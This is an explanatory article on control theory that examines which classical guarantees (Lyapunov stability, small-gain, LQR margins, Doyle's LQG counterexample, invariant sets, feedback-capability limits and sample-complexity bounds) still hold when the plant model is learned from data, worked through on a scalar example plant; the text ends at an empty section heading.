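# Which guarantees from classical control theory survive when the plant model is learned

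## What the classical guarantees promise and what they assume

Control theory studies how to steer a system while it runs. The system, called the plant, may be an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a robot arm. Sensors measure the plant, a controller uses the measurements to compute an input, and actuators apply that input, which changes what the sensors measure next. This circular arrangement is called feedback, and the plant and controller connected this way form a closed loop. A heated room and its thermostat are one example.

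Classical control theory often lets an engineer prove, before switching on a control loop, that it will settle at its target, that it will still settle if the plant differs somewhat from its description, that a temperature will stay under its limit, or that no other controller would perform better on a chosen measure. Each proof relies on a model, a mathematical description of how the plant responds to its inputs, and on assumptions about outside disturbances.

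Engineers traditionally derived the plant model from physics and corrected it with measurements. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work in which researchers instead fitted models to data with machine learning, or used reinforcement learning to train the controller, called a policy, directly through trial and error. A classical proof does not automatically apply to such a system. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. To judge a guarantee for a learned controller, one therefore has to know what the original proof assumed.

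### A plant that diverges when left alone

The state of a plant is the information that, together with the inputs and disturbances still to come, fixes its future. For a pendulum it is the angle and the speed. The example plant has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input that the controller sets, and w(t) is an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The target is x = 0.

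With no input and no disturbance, the state grows by 20% at every step. Starting from 1, it reaches 6.2 after ten steps and 38 after twenty. A plan computed in advance cannot fix this unless the engineer knows x(0) exactly. The single input u(0) = −1.2 x(0) would then send the state to zero and leave it there, but an error of 0.01 in the engineer's value of x(0) would grow to 0.38 after twenty steps and 91 after fifty.

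Feedback corrects the state at every step. With the rule u = −k x, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) + w(t). The factor 1.2 − k shrinks the state when it lies between −1 and 1, which is true for any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. The examples below use k = 0.794, which comes from a later optimality calculation and gives a factor of 0.406.

### Stability without and with disturbances

A target is asymptotically stable if the state stays near it after starting near it, and converges to it in the end. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove this without solving the equations of motion. One looks for an energy-like function V of the state, now called a Lyapunov function. It must be zero at the target and lie between two increasing functions of the distance from it. If the closed loop satisfies

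V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −α(|x(t)|)

at every state in some neighbourhood of the target, where α is zero at zero and increases from there, then the target is asymptotically stable. Any set of the form "V at most c" that fits inside the neighbourhood belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns. On the example plant V = x² works everywhere, because each step multiplies it by 0.406², or 0.165.

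The guarantee assumes that the plant's dynamics are known, because they are needed to compute the x(t+1) in the inequality. Checking the inequality with a learned model proves that the model is stable in closed loop, but not that the plant is.

Lyapunov's theorem in this form also sets the disturbance to zero. Input-to-state stability, a notion due to the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, removes that restriction. A closed loop has the property if

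|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

for every starting state and every bounded disturbance. The term β fades to zero with time, and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. On the example plant the bound is 0.406ᵗ |x(0)| + 1.68 max|w|, so disturbances of at most 0.1 leave the state within about 0.17 of the target in the long run. The Lyapunov test changes only slightly: V may now rise by an amount that depends on the size of w, on top of its usual decrease.

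For linear plants, ordinary stability implies this property, but for nonlinear plants it does not. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the counterexample dx/dt = −arctan x + u. Without an input, the state returns to zero from any starting point. However, the restoring term never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57) in magnitude, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. A robot arm that rotates and extends behaves similarly under a standard tracking controller. It settles for every fixed target, but some bounded moving targets cause a resonance that grows without limit.

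Calculating a numerical bound from this property requires a bound on w, which Gaussian noise does not have. The stochastic version in Schoellig and colleagues requires V to decrease on average, up to a constant, and guarantees only that the state stays bounded in mean square. On the example plant, independent noise of variance σ² gives the state a long-run variance of 1.2σ², but individual excursions can be of any size.

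### Small gains, for errors inside the loop

Often an engineer knows the model is wrong but can bound the error. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, covers this case. To apply it, the engineer splits the real loop into two blocks that feed each other. M is the closed loop as designed with the model, and Δ is everything the model leaves out. A block's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If M and Δ are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, the real loop is stable.

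The small-gain condition guarantees stability because any signal travelling once around the loop comes back smaller. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove the converse for linear systems. Scale the problem so that Δ may be any stable block with gain up to 1. If the gain of M reaches 1, some allowed Δ destabilises the loop. Relaxing the condition therefore requires knowing more about Δ than its size.

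Engineers usually know more about the model error than its size, and then the small-gain theorem is conservative. Suppose the example plant responds to m·u where the model has u. The model then omits (m − 1)u, which equals −0.794(m − 1)x under the feedback rule. The designed loop amplifies an added signal by at most 1.68, so the theorem certifies the loop when 0.794 × 1.68 × |m − 1| is below 1, that is, for m between 0.25 and 1.75. Checking directly that the factor 1.2 − 0.794m lies between −1 and 1 gives a range of 0.25 to 2.77. The lower limits agree, but the theorem's upper limit is much lower because its certificate also covers errors of the same size that vary with time or have the opposite sign.

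The usual ways to write Δ, as a term added to the model or multiplying it, assume that Δ is stable, and this assumption matters a lot for learned models. Dahleh and colleagues point out that it presumes the model captures the plant's unstable poles, the growth rates of the motions that diverge. For the example plant, the model would have to get the coefficient 1.2 exactly right, which no finite set of noisy data will achieve. They instead put Δ in a feedback path around the model, which lets the unstable poles move. In that form, the small-gain theorem certifies the controller for any true coefficient between 0.61 and 1.79.

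### The cheapest controller for a known linear plant

Many controllers can stabilise the same plant. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the one that minimises a chosen cost. For the example plant, the cost is the sum of x² + u² over all future steps, which penalises both deviation and control effort.

Suppose the lowest achievable cost from state x is p x² for some number p. One step of the best policy has to satisfy

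p x² = minimum over u of [ x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2p/(1 + p) · x. Substituting that back gives the scalar Riccati equation, p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0, whose positive root is p = 1.952. The gain is then 1.2 × 1.952/2.952 = 0.794, and the closed-loop factor is 1.2 − 0.794 = 0.406. From x = 1, the total cost is 1.952, compared with 2.44 for u = −1.2x, which brings the state to zero in one step, and 5.7 for a smaller gain of 0.3.

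The cost function is also a Lyapunov function, since 1.952x² falls at each step by exactly that step's cost. The same argument, written with matrices, applies to plants with many states. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Kashyap and Lessard, 2023) lists the conditions: some input can stabilise the plant, every motion that would otherwise diverge affects the cost, and every input has a positive cost.

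Optimality depends on the plant's exact coefficients and is the first guarantee lost when they are wrong. If the true plant responds to 2u but the model assumes u, the controller designed for the model still stabilises the plant, multiplying the state by −0.39 at each step. But its cost from x = 1 is 1.92, compared with 1.30 for the controller that is optimal for the true plant.

### How much error the regulator tolerates

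Engineers measure tolerance by stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the signal at some point in the loop can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the largest lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can absorb. In continuous time, with the full state measured, an LQR loop is guaranteed to stay stable under any gain factor above one half or any phase shift up to 60°.

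*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives them from an identity due to Rudolf Kalman. Cut the loop at the plant input and let L(jω) be the response around it at frequency ω. For a single input, the identity implies

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

The loop becomes unstable when the curve traced by L is pushed across the point −1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a circle of radius 1 around that point, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Moving a point of the curve on the real axis to −1 therefore requires scaling the loop down to a half or less, and scaling it up can't do it. The 60° phase margin comes from the same circle, which meets the unit circle around the origin 60° either side of −1.

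This theorem covers every plant and every choice of weights that meets the conditions, which is why people still design with LQR. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a study of an aircraft's rolling oscillation, found that a competing controller had margins as large as LQR's on the plant it studied. The paper still argues for LQR because its input margins hold at every flight condition without a fresh calculation. The guarantee applies only at the inputs. With the study's disturbance estimator added, the yaw-rate measurement has a finite upper gain limit of 32 dB, about a factor of 40.

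The classical gain and phase margins also each assume that only one of the two quantities changes. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) describes a system that tolerates a gain of 3.6 alone or a phase shift of 29.1° alone. A disk margin, which allows both to change at once, guarantees a smaller range, with gains from 0.63 to 1.59 and phase shifts up to 25.8°. Kashyap and Lessard note that, with several inputs, the margins hold for each input separately only if the cost has no terms that mix the inputs. With such terms, an arbitrarily small error in one channel can destabilise some plants.

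Digital controllers lose part of the guarantee. Oranc and Phillips observe in *Improving Stability Margins in Discrete-Time LQG Controllers* that discrete-time LQR lacks the continuous-time margins but approaches them as the sampling period shrinks. The example plant's loop stays stable if the true input gain is between 0.25 and 2.77 times the modelled one. The lower limit is better than the theorem's one half, but the upper limit is finite rather than infinite, and the phase margin is 56° rather than at least 60°. Sampling the same underlying plant ten times as often, with the cost rescaled to match, raises the upper limit to about 19.

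In discrete time, a bound that depends on the design replaces the constant 1 in Kalman's inequality. For the example plant, the squared distance from the Nyquist curve to −1 is at least 1/(1 + p), or 0.34, so the curve stays at least 0.58 away. *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator* (Shaked, 1986) derives general margins, which also depend on the matrices of the particular regulator. These margins are still guarantees, but one has to know the matrices to state them.

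### Doyle's counterexample

Most plants don't have every state measured. The standard remedy is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements, and apply the LQR gain to the estimate. This combination, called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), is optimal for a known linear plant with known Gaussian noise. Its stability margins were an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

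His plant has two states, one measurement y, process noise w and measurement noise v:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the process noise has intensity σ relative to the measurement noise. The optimal regulator applies a gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) to both estimated states, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with a gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the plant receive m·u while the filter still uses m = 1. Stability requires both

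1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

As d and f grow, the range of m that satisfies both conditions shrinks towards m = 1. At q = σ = 60 both gains equal 10, and the loop can be stable only if m is between 0.92 and 1.01, so one per cent too much actuator strength destabilises it. Reducing q and σ hardly helps, because d and f never fall below 4 and the upper limit therefore never exceeds 1.0625. With both states measured, the same regulator gain of 10 stabilises the plant for every m above 0.2.

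The designer knew every coefficient of the plant and the controller was optimal, but it failed on a plant whose input gain was a little over one per cent higher than the model's. An optimal controller can therefore lack robustness even when no learning is involved. Doyle added that the margins get worse as the control weight shrinks or the assumed process noise grows, and engineers had been making those adjustments in the hope of a less sensitive loop. He advised testing the margins of each design.

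The stability margins of an LQG design still have to be checked. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports LQG designs for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. All the designs that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had poor phase margins. Oranc and Phillips describe one repair, which is to design the filter with fictitious noise at the plant input. This restores the LQR margins in the limit of large noise, but the filter is then no longer optimal for the actual noise.

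Doyle's plant also exposes a weakness of LQR itself. With both states measured again and f still at 10, the loop remains stable if the input gain falls by almost 80 per cent or rises without limit. But it diverges if the coefficient of x₂ in the first equation drops from 1 to just under 0.9. Zhang and Fu (1996) warned in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators* that an LQR loop can have a very small margin against changes in the open-loop plant. LQR's gain and phase margins protect against errors that enter with the input, but a model fitted to data has errors in all its coefficients.

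### Limits that the state must never cross

Stability concerns where the state ends up, while a constraint, such as a maximum temperature, must hold at every moment along the way. A controller that meets the constraint now may be unable to keep meeting it.

Suppose the example plant must keep |x| at or below 1, its actuator can deliver at most 0.2 in either direction, and disturbances reach at most 0.1. The state 0.8 is within the limit, but under the worst disturbance, even with the actuator pushing back at full strength, the state moves to 0.86, then 0.93, then 1.02.

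The remedy is an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the whole set lies within the constraints, every trajectory that starts in it always satisfies them. If the controller has not yet been chosen, each state in the set must have some allowed input that keeps the next state in the set under every possible disturbance. In the example, the edge c of the set must satisfy 1.2c − 0.2 + 0.1 ≤ c, so the largest such set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Safety filters, which correct a proposed input only when it would break a constraint, usually use such a set.

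The proof uses a known worst-case disturbance, and the result can be very sensitive to its value. If the true worst case is 0.15, the largest invariant set shrinks by half, to the interval [−0.25, 0.25]. Above 0.167, no invariant set exists, and no controller can keep the constraint against every disturbance.

### Why model error is not an ordinary disturbance

Write f̂(x, u) for a learned model's prediction of the next state. The plant's actual next state is then

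x(t+1) = f̂(x, u) + e(x, u) + w

where e is the model error. On paper e sits just where w sits, and it is tempting to treat the two alike. Schoellig and colleagues do merge them into a single term and assume that it stays in a bounded set. This is legitimate as long as the bound holds at every state and input the loop will visit.

Model error makes that condition hard to meet. Unlike a gust of wind, model error changes when the autopilot is retuned, because it depends on the state and the input, and the controller influences both. A bound measured under one controller can therefore fail under another.

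Suppose, as a deliberately bad case, that the learned model has u where the true plant has 3u and is otherwise correct, so the model error is e = 2u. An engineer collects data with inputs of at most 0.05, so the error in the data never exceeds 0.1. Input-to-state stability with a disturbance of 0.1 would put the state within 0.17 of the target. But the controller u = −0.794x multiplies the real state by 1.2 − 3 × 0.794 = −1.18 at each step, so the state swings from one side of the target to the other and grows by 18 per cent a step. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound of 0.1 held for the data but not in the closed loop, where a larger state produces a larger input and therefore a larger error.

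A constant error bound can also be too conservative. If the true plant responds to 2u, then e = u, and the error vanishes as the state approaches zero. The loop converges exactly to the target, but an analysis with a constant bound would guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of it. This case calls for a bound that shrinks with the state and the input, though getting one from data requires further assumptions.

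The analysis has to account for how the model error depends on the state and input. Brunke and colleagues do this by splitting the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part that is a function of the state, the input and the noise. Robust control then assumes a known bound on the unknown part. The small-gain theorem also preserves the dependence, because the uncertainty Δ takes its input from the loop. In each case the proof holds given the bound, but when the model is learned, the bound is itself an estimate. The table shows how this affects each guarantee.

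| Guarantee | Assumption its proof uses | What learning the model does to the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | Known dynamics, from which to compute the next state | The computed next state is the model's. The decrease in V has to exceed whatever the model error can add. |
| Input-to-state stability, as a numerical bound | Disturbance with a known bound | Model error joins the disturbance and depends on state and input. A bound seen in the data may fail under a new controller. |
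| Small-gain stability | Known bound on the gain of the unmodelled part; in the common forms, exact unstable poles | The bound becomes an estimate from finite data, and the unstable poles have errors too. |
| LQR optimality | Known linear plant and known quadratic cost | The controller is optimal for the model only. The plant pays an extra cost that depends on the model error. |
| LQR gain and phase margins | Full state measured, error entering at the plant input; for half to infinity and 60°, continuous time | The margins hold around the model. Errors in the other learned coefficients fall outside them. |
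| LQG optimality, with no guaranteed margin | Known linear plant, cost and noise statistics | Even a small model error can destabilise the loop, so each design needs its own check. |
| Constraint satisfaction through an invariant set | Known worst-case disturbance | The worst case has to include the model error at every state in the set. If the bound is too small, the set may not be invariant. |

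## Checking whether any controller could cope with what is unknown

Sometimes an engineer knows too little about a plant for any controller to work. Control theory has impossibility theorems that prove this, and they are worth checking before collecting data or training a policy. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo defines a feedback law as any rule that computes the input from the measurements made so far. This includes a fixed gain, a controller that refits its model at every step, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so a theorem about all feedback laws applies to learned controllers too.

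### How steep an unknown plant may be

Suppose the plant is

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t)

where the function f is unknown and the disturbance w stays within some unknown bound. The engineer knows only a limit on how steep f is. For some finite constant A,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + A for all x and y

The constant A lets f jump locally, so L limits how fast f can change only over long distances. The smallest L that works is called the generalised Lipschitz slope of f.

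Xie and Guo proved in 2000 that a single feedback law can keep the state bounded for every f of slope L if L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91). If L is at or above that value, every feedback law fails for some f. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls this threshold the Xie-Guo constant.

The reason for such an odd number becomes clear if one treats the problem as a game. An opponent makes up f as the game goes on and only has to respect the slope limit. Say the state has just landed outside the range visited so far, at a distance d from the nearest visited state. The controller has seen the value of f at that neighbour, but at the new state f can differ from it by up to Ld in either direction. The best the controller can do is subtract the neighbour's value and aim for the middle of the visited range, which is how the law in Guo's survey works. The opponent then makes it miss by the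 full Ld. If the visited range has width W, the next state lands outside it by Ld − W/2, and the range widens by that amount. Ignoring A and w, successive excursions satisfy

d(t+1) = (L + ½) d(t) − L d(t−1)

For slopes above 1, the excursions can grow forever only if the equation z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 has real roots, which requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, or L ≥ 3/2 + √2. With L = 2.5, a first excursion of 1 leads to excursions of 2, 3.5, 5.5, 7.75, 9.5, 9.1 and 3.6 before the state returns to the visited range. With L = 3, the excursions never stop, and in the long run each is twice as large as the last. Each observation gives the controller some information about f, but the state moves beyond the visited range faster than the observations accumulate.

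The example plant has a slope of 1.2, so a controller could keep its state bounded even if the plant were not known to be linear. Boundedness is a weak guarantee, though, because at L = 2.5 the range the state visits ends up 42 times as wide as its first excursion.

### The threshold falls towards 1 as the number of states grows

Most plants have more than one state. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, solved the same problem for d states, each with its own input. There is again an exact threshold, and for large d it is approximately

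1 + (log d)/(2d)

If the slope is at or above a certain threshold, then for every feedback law there is a plant whose state goes to infinity, even without disturbances. The threshold is always above 1 and never rises as the number of states increases. It is between 1.4 and 2.91 for two states, and Liu proves that it is below 1.141 for 100 states and below 1.020 for 1,000. A slope of 1.2 is therefore manageable with one or two states but not with 100.

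One of Liu's control laws helps show why. It finds the nearest visited state, assumes that f has the same value at the current state, and steers toward the starting point. Apart from the constants, the next state lies at most L times as far from the start as the current state lies from its nearest neighbour. A state can stay far from all earlier states for a long time in 100 dimensions, but not on a line. Take a plant that stretches the state by a factor of 1.2 at each step and turns it into a new direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The nearest visited state is always the starting point, so the state keeps growing by 20% a step. By the time the plant has used up all its directions, the early states are so close to the start, compared with the current state, that the plant can use the same directions again.

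This plant is linear. Without disturbances, a controller designed for linear plants could calculate all the coefficients from 101 transitions and then cancel the growth. (If it used the nearest-neighbour law until then, the state would already have grown by a factor of about 80 million.) Without knowing the form of f, nobody can stabilise the plant. In high dimension, then, a stability guarantee has to rest mostly on prior structure. A flexible model with only a smoothness assumption can't support such a guarantee for 100 states unless the unknown part has a slope barely above 1.

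Only the slope of the unknown part matters. If the engineer has a model f̂ and the inputs can cancel its prediction, setting u = −f̂(x) + v leaves x(t+1) = e(x) + v + w, where e is the model error. The theorem then applies to e. If the engineer knows that the example plant's coefficient is between 1.0 and 1.4, a model with 1.2 leaves an error of slope at most 0.2, which would be harmless in any number of dimensions. But like any bound on model error, this one has to hold everywhere the state might go.

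The theorem leaves out several things that can make a real problem easier:

- **Parametric knowledge.** Guo's survey covers plants of the form x(t+1) = θg(x) + u + w, where g is known, θ is a single unknown number and w is Gaussian noise. Feedback can stabilise them if g grows more slowly than the fourth power of x. A cubic plant has no slope limit at all and still qualifies. This tolerance shrinks as the number of unknown coefficients rises.
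- **Faster sampling.** Over a short time step the next state is close to the current one, so less is unknown. For a scalar plant in continuous time whose dynamics grow at most like L|x|, Guo reports that a stabilising law exists if L times the sampling period is below log 4, or 1.39, and that none exists if it is above 7.53. Nobody had closed the gap between the two when he wrote.
- **Ordinary plants.** The theorem says that each law fails on some plant, which may look nothing like the one in the laboratory.

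The theorem also makes the control problem easier by assuming that every state has its own input and that the engineer knows exactly what each input does. Many real plants have fewer inputs than states.

### Linear plants that take exponentially long to stabilise

The Xie-Guo threshold does not apply to a linear plant with unknown coefficients, because a finite list of numbers describes the plant. Under favourable conditions, the amount of data needed to control it grows only polynomially with the number of states. But *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies classes of linear plants for which any method needs exponentially many samples.

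Their example is a chain of n states. The input acts only on the last state, and each state passes a fraction μ of its value to the one before it. The first state obeys

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) ± μx₂(t) + w(t)

It never decays by itself, so the controller has to act on it through the chain. The engineer doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. A feedback gain that stabilises the plant with one sign destabilises it with the other, so the controller has to find out. But by the time an input reaches the first state, it has shrunk by a factor of μⁿ, while the noise there has variance 1. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that any method which picks a stabilising gain with failure probability at most δ needs

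N σᵤ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)²ⁿ⁻² ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ))

where N is the number of samples and σᵤ² the average power of the input. With μ = 0.5, unit input power and a 5% chance of failure, ten states require about 250,000 samples and twenty require about 260 billion.

The exponent in the general result is the controllability index, which is the number of steps the inputs need to reach every state. It equals the number of states in a chain with one input, and it is 1 when every state has its own input. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with this index, as long as the couplings stay above some minimum. A plant with 1,000 states can therefore need relatively few samples if its index is only 3.

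The example has limited reach because its couplings are weaker than 1 and its noise acts on only one state. Noise helps identification by moving states that the inputs barely reach. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) had shown that if noise or inputs excite every state directly, ordinary least squares identifies the plant from polynomially many samples. But Tsiamis and colleagues show that for a plant built around a chain of integrators, even when noise excites every state, the extra LQR cost incurred while learning the controller during operation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

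### When two similar plants need different controllers

An engineer doesn't always need to know which plant is the true one. If the example plant responds to bu instead of u, the rule u = −kx stabilises it whenever bk is between 0.2 and 2.2. One value of k therefore works for two plants if their values of b have the same sign and differ by a factor of less than 11. Plants that share a stabilising controller are called co-stabilisable. The controller has to tell the candidates apart only when they are not co-stabilisable.

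Two nearly identical plants do not always share a stabilising controller. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. It uses a similar chain, but here the first state grows by a factor r at each step and noise excites every state. The two candidate plants are identical except that in the second, the input also acts directly on the first state, with a small strength m. A single gain can stabilise both only if m is below (2v/(r−1))ⁿ, where v is the coupling along the chain.

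With r = 1.2, v = 0.05 and n = 10, a single gain can stabilise both plants only if m is below 0.001. The chain is so weak that controlling the first state through it takes a gain of more than a million on that state, and with a gain that large, even a tiny direct path has a huge effect. With m = 0.002, inputs as strong as the noise and a 5% chance of failure, any method needs about a million samples to find a stabilising gain for whichever plant it faces. Identifying the coefficients to ordinary accuracy is easy here, but stabilisation is hard because it requires far greater accuracy.

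In a simulation, Zeng, Liu and their co-authors treated this coefficient as the only unknown, estimated it by least squares and designed an LQR controller from the estimate. The amount of data needed for 90% of the runs to produce a stabilising controller still grew exponentially with the number of states.

The result assumes a static gain, which uses only the current state. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) shows that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both plants of the 2023 example. On the example plant, memory also removes the limit of 11 on the ratio between the two input gains. So part of the difficulty in the 2023 result comes from using a static gain. How much memory is needed is unknown. In the paper's experiments with a controller that used the three latest states, the tolerable difference between plants still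 shrank exponentially as the number of state variables rose from two to five.

There is a proof that no linear controller, however long its memory, stabilises both x(t+1) = 1.2x + u and x(t+1) = 1.2x − u, which differ only in the sign of the input's effect. The same holds for the 2022 chain. An adaptive controller can still stabilise the scalar pair by trying an input and observing which way the state moves, but on the long chain this test takes exponentially many samples.

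### Skipping the model doesn't avoid the problem

Reinforcement learning often works without a model. Policy gradient methods, for example, run the plant, estimate how the cost changes with each controller parameter, and adjust the parameters accordingly. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) examines how accurate such an estimate can be for a given amount of data and input power. It compares two plants that produce almost the same data but have different gradients, so no estimator can be accurate for both.

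For a scalar plant that diverges when left alone and responds to its input u through the term bu, the unavoidable error in estimating the gradient near the optimal controller goes to infinity as b goes to zero and the engineer loses control over the unstable motion. Ziemann and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of a borderline-stable plant with two different estimators, one of which fitted a model first. Some of this growth is a matter of scale, because the bound is on the absolute error and the control cost also rises as b shrinks. But the error can also grow exponentially with the number of states, and they prove this even for a class of plants that are stable without control.

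Learning gets harder again when the sensors don't measure the whole state. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, derive a lower bound on the extra cost that any method pays for learning a linear controller from recorded data. Once there is enough data for the bound to apply, it is proportional to

(sensitivity of the cost to each coefficient) × (difficulty of estimating that coefficient) ÷ (number of recorded runs)

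summed over the unknown coefficients. They evaluated it on a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, the one whose LQG controller has almost no stability margin. As the measurement noise and the control penalty shrink together, the sensitivity grows as their power −3/2, while the difficulty of estimation hardly changes. A hundredfold reduction therefore multiplies the data requirement by 1,000. Feeding the policy a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, can't beat the bound. Designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact comes within a factor of two of it in the long run, so the difficulty lies in the plant and the data, and a cleverer algorithm would gain little.

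### Bode's integral

Even with a perfect model, feedback can't reduce disturbances at every frequency. Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, cites Hendrik Bode's integral formula, published in 1945, as a fundamental limitation of feedback. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which the loop multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. In discrete time, if an input takes at least one step to affect the measurement, every stable linear loop satisfies

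average of log|S(ω)| over all frequencies = sum of log|p| over the unstable poles p

The sum covers the plant's unstable poles and any that the controller itself adds.

The example plant has one unstable pole, at 1.2, so the average is log 1.2, or 0.18. With k = 0.794, the loop multiplies the effect of a constant disturbance by 0.34 and the effect of one that alternates in sign at every step by 1.56. Another gain would move the amplification to other frequencies but leave the average unchanged. To achieve a tenfold reduction over the slowest quarter of the frequency range, the loop has to amplify by a factor of 2.7 on average over the rest.

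This also limits robustness. The distance from the Nyquist curve to the point −1 is 1/|S|, and |S| has to reach at least 1.2 at some frequency, so the curve comes within 0.83 of −1 whatever linear controller the engineer uses. For a plant that triples at every step, it comes within 0.33. The faster a plant diverges, the less model error any linear controller can tolerate. The formula holds for any linear policy, whatever method produced its coefficients, but it may not hold in this form for a nonlinear one.

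### Recognising a hard case

A rough model is usually enough to show that a plant may be too uncertain for any controller. The engineer can begin with the actuators, checking how many steps an input takes to reach each unstable motion and how much it weakens along the way. A long chain of weak couplings is a warning, as is a design that needs enormous gains. An unknown sign anywhere on the path from the input to an unstable state is worse, because no single linear controller can stabilize the plant for both signs.

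If the shape of the dynamics is uncertain, rather than just a few coefficients, the quantity to estimate is the maximum slope of the model error. The steepest slope in the data is only a lower limit on that maximum. If it already exceeds the threshold above which no controller can cope, given the system's number of states, more data of the same kind won't help, and the engineer needs more knowledge of the structure of the dynamics.

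For a linear plant, a more systematic check is to draw several models that fit what is known and search for one controller that stabilises them all. A standard method looks for one gain and one Lyapunov function that work for every model. On two versions of the example plant, it found a shared gain for input-gain ratios up to 10.99, almost the full 11. If the search succeeds, the engineer can stabilise the plant without further learning, provided that the true plant is among the models. A failed search doesn't rule out a shared controller because, as Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier point out, the method can't exploit a controller's memory.

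If the engineer finds no shared controller, the remaining question is whether a practical experiment could tell the models apart. With the full state measured and Gaussian noise, the engineer squares the difference between two models' predictions of the next state, divides by twice the noise variance and adds up the results over all planned samples. For a 5% chance of failure, the total has to reach about 1.9. Suppose the example plant responds to either +0.01u or −0.01u, with input and noise of unit variance. Each sample then contributes 0.0002, so the experiment needs about 9,500 samples. Because the plant diverges, the engineer would have to collect them in hundreds of short runs.

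Lee and colleagues provide code that calculates how hard a given linear plant is to learn when the sensors measure only part of its state. They also recommend treating the plant as part of the design. Adding an actuator halfway along a chain, or a sensor on a previously hidden state, can reduce the data needed by more than any change of learning algorithm.

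## Learning a model and bounding its error

If some controller could work for the plant, the next step is to collect data and fit a model. Fitting is routine, but bounding the model's error is hard. Every later guarantee depends on such a bound, and data alone never provide one. Each method below therefore adds an assumption about the plant, and some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

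### Least squares for a linear plant

Suppose an engineer knows that the example plant has the form x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), but not that a = 1.2 and b = 1. The engineer can estimate a and b by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the predicted and measured next states. The engineer runs 300 one-step experiments, drawing each starting state and input independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. If the noise w(t) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01. With 95% confidence, the true pair (a, b) lies within 0.025 of the estimated pair.

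This confidence region is a circle because the data cover states and inputs equally. In general it is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. If z stacks the state and input of one sample, and V is the sum of zzᵀ over all samples, the estimation error is (Σwzᵀ)V⁻¹, where w is the noise. The error is therefore small when V is large in every direction, which is called persistent excitation.

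The textbook ellipsoid assumes independent samples, but samples from one long run are dependent because each state still carries the effect of earlier noise. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) presents a bound that holds for dependent samples, even if a controller computed the inputs from earlier measurements. With the numbers above, its scalar form gives a radius of 0.034 instead of 0.025, a modest increase. The engineer can compute everything in the bound from the data except the size of the noise.

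Once a run is long enough to excite every direction, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data. The number of samples needed also grows in proportion to the number of states and inputs. Slower plants can be easier to learn, even though their successive samples are more alike. For x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), the standard error after T steps is about √((1 − a²)/T), a classical result that Tsiamis and colleagues quote. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.032 for a = 0 and 0.014 for a = 0.9. The noise pushes the slower plant further from zero, which makes its dynamics easier to see.

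These forecasts for a single run assume that the plant doesn't diverge without control, which rules out the example plant. The engineer can instead use many short runs, as above, or first stabilise the plant with a rough controller. Data collected under a controller may not identify the plant, though. If the input is exactly −0.794x at every step, the data show only that the state shrinks by a factor of 0.406. Every pair with a − 0.794b = 0.406 fits equally well, including a = 0.406 and b = 0, a plant that is stable without control and unaffected by its input. Adding a small random signal to the input removes the ambiguity.

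### Constant, proportional and probabilistic bounds

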